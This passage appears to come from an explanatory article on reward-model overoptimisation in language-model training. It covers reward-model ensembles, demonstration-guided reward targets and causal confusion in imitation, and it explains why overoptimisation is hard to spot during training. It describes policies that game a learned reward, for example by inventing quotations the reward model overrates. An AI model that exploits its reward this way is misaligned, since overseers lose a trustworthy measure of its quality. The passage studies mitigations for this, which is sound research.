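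Developers can reduce overoptimisation without collecting more judgements by training an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons and lowering the score where the models disagree, for example by using the lowest score. Suppose three models score one answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another at 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The second has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but its lowest score is 0.2 against 0.9, so the policy learns to prefer the first. In a setting like Gao and colleagues', Thomas Coste and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) found that this kind of scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimisation, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation.

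Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles help, especially if the models differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, but that some exploits survive because all the models make the same mistake. This would probably happen with the feeding robot, since every reward model trained on approaches from the front can confuse −x with −|x|. Ensembles protect against errors that vary between models, so they are a poor substitute for comparisons that show the situations missing from the training data.

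Demonstrations can also set a target for the reward. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Mathieu Rita and colleagues (2024) train the policy to match the scores that human demonstrations receive instead of maximising the score. If a demonstration scores 4, a response that scores 9 is as far from the target as one that scores −1, so the policy gains nothing by finding an extremely high score. On three language tasks, the method performed about as well as carefully tuned alternatives while reducing overoptimisation. However, it also penalises responses that score higher because they are better than the demonstration.

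### Is pure imitation safer?

Imitation is also prone to confusion about features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats reward confusion as a form of causal confusion, which researchers had already studied in behaviour cloning. A cloned driving policy whose input includes the dashboard brake light may learn to brake when the light is on, because the two always occur together in the recordings. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving an imitator more information made it perform worse for this reason.

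Good imitation roughly preserves the frequency of a rare mistake, whereas optimising against a learned reward can make it common. If 1 in 1,000 demonstrated summaries contains an invented quotation, a policy that imitates them well will invent a quotation about once in 1,000 summaries. The best-of-1,000 policy in the earlier example does so 63% of the time. A cloned robot can also end up in unfamiliar situations through accumulated slips, as Ross and Bagnell's analysis shows, but training on a learned reward pushes a policy towards whichever unfamiliar situation the reward model overrates most.

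Overoptimisation is also harder to notice during training than the failure of a cloned policy. A cloned policy that starts to fail usually looks bad to anyone who runs it, and its training objective doesn't reward the failure. When an overoptimised policy starts to get worse, its learned reward keeps rising, and the reward model's accuracy on its old comparisons doesn't change.

But developers who stay with imitation give up the improvement that comes before the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy at d = 0 was trained only on demonstrations, and moderate optimisation raised its score from the large model. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the policy becomes worse than it was at d = 0 once d exceeds about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Developers cannot find either point from the learned reward, so they need new judgements of the policy's current outputs to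 know when to stop.
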